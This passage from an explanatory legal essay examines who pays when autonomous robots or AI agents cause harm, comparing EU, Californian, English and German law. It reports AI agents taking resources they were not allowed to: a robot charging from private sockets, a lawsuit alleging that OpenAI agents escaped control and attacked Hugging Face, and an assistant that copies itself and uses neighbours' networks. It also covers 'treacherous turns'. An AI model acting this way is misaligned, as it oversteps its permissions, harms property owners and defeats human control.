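| The socket catches fire and damages a tenant's furniture upstairs | Yes |
| The same fire destroys the shop's stock | No, because the stock is only for business |
| A householder's electricity bill rises | Almost certainly not |
| The robot takes a spare battery from a garage | Probably not, because taking is neither damage nor destruction |

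For losses the directive covers, a claim under it is easier to prove than a negligence claim. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

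The European Union directive also covers machines that learn. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a California negligence suit, by contrast, the claimant has to prove that the problem was foreseeable.

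The EU had planned a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and would have presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made it official that October.

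The shopkeeper probably hasn't lost much by this. The proposal let each country decide which losses count, and its provision for demanding evidence applied only to AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, which might not include a delivery robot. The proposal could have mattered more to someone with a large loss and no access to the system's records.

### The state as claimant

A government can sue over conduct that harms many people even if no single victim has lost enough to go to court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs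 the public.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking repayment for people who lost money and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

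The complaint argues that OpenAI is responsible even though the agents acted independently. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, it is strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable, since a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times can expect it to happen again. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many of the incidents came before July and how serious they were.

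The California Attorney General also argues that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A shopkeeper who has to buy a lock for an outdoor socket could make the same complaint.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. This response may persuade a judge not to impose further orders on OpenAI. But saying that every major lab has identified the problem could weaken OpenAI's position on foreseeability, because it implies that OpenAI knew about the problem too.

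Bonta's claims against OpenAI are still allegations, and no ruling had become public by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covered his remarks a week after he sued. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm linked to ChatGPT, on broader claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

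A similar suit could cost a robot company more than fixing its software. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 robots made about 1,100 unauthorised draws a year, and shopkeepers noticed 22 of them. At $2,500 each, penalties for those 22 would total $55,000, slightly more than the $50,000 software fix. If the state obtained the company's logs and a court counted every draw, the total could reach $2.75 million. The state would first have to show that the draws were an unlawful or unfair business practice, and a judge may set a lower penalty.

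### One robot in three places

Suppose a delivery robot, made by one company and operated by another, charges at a shop every night for a year. Its planning software chose the socket, which its map marks as private, and nobody at the operating company knew. The electricity costs the shop $67. On the last night the robot's plug overheats and ruins the socket, which costs $300 to replace. The shop first pays its own electricity bill, and anyone who wants the money back must show that this robot took the power. Readings from a small meter on the socket's circuit and the robot's charging log would be the best evidence.

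In California, the shopkeeper can sue the robot company for negligence over the damaged socket. The shopkeeper must prove that the company failed to take ordinary care, perhaps by not testing how the robot handled private sockets, and that this caused the damage. The company can't use the robot's autonomy as a defense. If a defect in the plug made it overheat, the shopkeeper can also sue the maker without proving carelessness. If a court found the maker 70% at fault and the robot company 30%, the shopkeeper could still collect the full $300 from either, and the two would have to settle their shares between themselves.

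The shopkeeper could sue for conversion to recover the $67, but would have to persuade the court to treat the robot's act as the company's. A claim for unjust enrichment may be simpler. The shopkeeper would seek payment for the benefit the company received at the shop's expense, which was a year of charging that the company would otherwise have done at its depot.

In England, the shopkeeper can sue the robot company for negligence over the damage to the shop's socket, but *Spartan Steel* suggests that the claim won't cover the electricity unless the court accepts that it was the shop's property. English product liability law covers only property that people mainly use privately, so it doesn't cover the socket.

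Trespass to land may help the shopkeeper more, since the robot pushed a plug into the shop's wall. In *League Against Cruel Sports v Scott* (1985), a hunt's hounds repeatedly ran onto land where the owner banned hunting. The judge held that the master of the hunt was liable if he intended the hounds to enter or failed to control them properly. By analogy, the shopkeeper would have to prove that the robot company sent out its robot without proper control. They would not have to prove any loss, and the court could award a reasonable fee for the use of the wall and socket.

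In Germany, the shopkeeper has a good claim for the electricity. Section 812 of the civil code requires anyone who gains something at another's expense without a legal basis to give it back or pay its value. The shopkeeper must prove that the robot company got electricity from the shop's supply. The claim does not require fault, and it is available even though German law does not classify electricity as a thing.

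Compensation for the socket is harder to get, because the claimant normally has to prove that the robot company damaged it intentionally or carelessly. The new product liability law doesn't cover the socket, even if the robot goes into service after 8 December, because the shop uses it only for business. If the robot had charged at a private house, the householder could claim the $300 from the maker by proving that a defect in the robot ruined the socket.

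| Place | Who should pay for the electricity, and why | Who should pay for the socket, and why |
|---|---|---|
| California | The robot company, probably for unjust enrichment | The robot company if it was careless, or the maker if the plug was defective |
| England | The robot company, if it failed to control the robot | The robot company, if it was careless |
| Germany | The robot company, whether or not it was at fault | The robot company, if it was careless |

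In all three places, the landlord may own the socket and would then have the claim. The robot company may also have a contract that lets it recover from the maker some of what it pays.

Each of these claims is worth very little. Filing in a California small claims court costs at least $30, and half a day away from the shop could easily cost the shopkeeper more than the electricity was worth. A shopkeeper who wins can normally recover the fee, but not the lost time. Most people would write to the company instead, and a sensible company would pay.

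### Would other rules work better?

One proposal is to make a robot's owner or operator strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm the robot caused even if they had been careful. Germany has long applied such a rule to motor vehicles, except those that can't exceed 20 km/h. A Starship delivery robot has a top speed of 6 km/h, well below that limit. Under strict liability, a shopkeeper wouldn't have to work out what was wrong with the robot's software. The operator chose to put the robot on the street and is in a better position to find the fault.

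Critics object that careful companies would pay as much per accident as careless ones, and that the cost might keep useful robots off the street. Supporters reply that careful companies would have fewer accidents, and that victims would bear the cost if the companies didn't.

Strict liability would still do little to prevent the theft of electricity. The 1,100 unauthorised draws in the earlier example are worth about $198 a year at 18 cents each. Even if every shopkeeper noticed and claimed, the company would save money by paying them instead of spending $50,000 to change its software. But people also want to decide who uses their property, and payment for the electricity does not compensate them for losing that choice. If the electricity were all that mattered, it would be reasonable to leave the software alone.

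In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for punitive damages, on top of compensation for the immediate loss, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could have been a catastrophe. Such damages would make developers pay for risks so large that no company could compensate the victims afterwards. A robot that takes 18 cents' worth of power without permission might be evidence of such a risk in a far more capable system built on the same model. But a court would have to quantify a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

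Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay for serious damage. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for robots would save a person with a burnt flat from having to sue both the maker and the operator. If one robot in 1,000 caused a $50,000 fire each year, the expected cost would be $50 per robot per year. An insurer might charge less to a company that used a list of permitted docks and kept good logs.

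Insurers have little experience of losses caused by machines that take power or goods without permission, so their first prices would be partly guesswork. A policy that made the customer pay the first $500 of each claim would never cover a stolen charge, because the electricity would be worth less than that. An insurer could also face thousands of claims at once if one software update made every robot in a city misbehave on the same night.

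All these rules assume that somebody can tell which machine caused the harm and who was responsible. This is fairly easy with a delivery robot that has a company's name on its side. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder case. A householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the companies behind the others deny that their agents exceeded instructions.

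The article's solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give other AI systems narrow permissions, such as to spend up to $5 at certain chargers. A victim could trace a certified action to the A-corp and its owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

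Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence the AI systems directly. They argue that instrumental convergence, usually a reason to expect AI systems to take resources, can be used to make them behave. An AI system that lost a lawsuit would lose resources it needs, so it would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

The incentive works only if the expected cost of taking resources exceeds their value. Suppose an A-corp can take 18 cents' worth of power with a 2% chance of being caught. If it has to pay only the price of the power when caught, the expected cost is about a third of a cent, so a system that pursues only resources will take it. Damages would have to exceed $9 per charge to deter it. No amount would deter a system that expected to become too powerful to punish. The article lists such "treacherous turns" among the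 objections it addresses, along with the danger that AI systems could gradually gain too much economic power.

A company could also abuse the arrangement by putting its riskiest robots in an A-corp with almost no money, so that victims would win in court but collect nothing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that treating AI systems as legal persons could let the companies that profit from them avoid liability. Requiring each A-corp to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money would reduce this risk. If an agent acted without a certificate, though, the victim would still have to find out whose it was.
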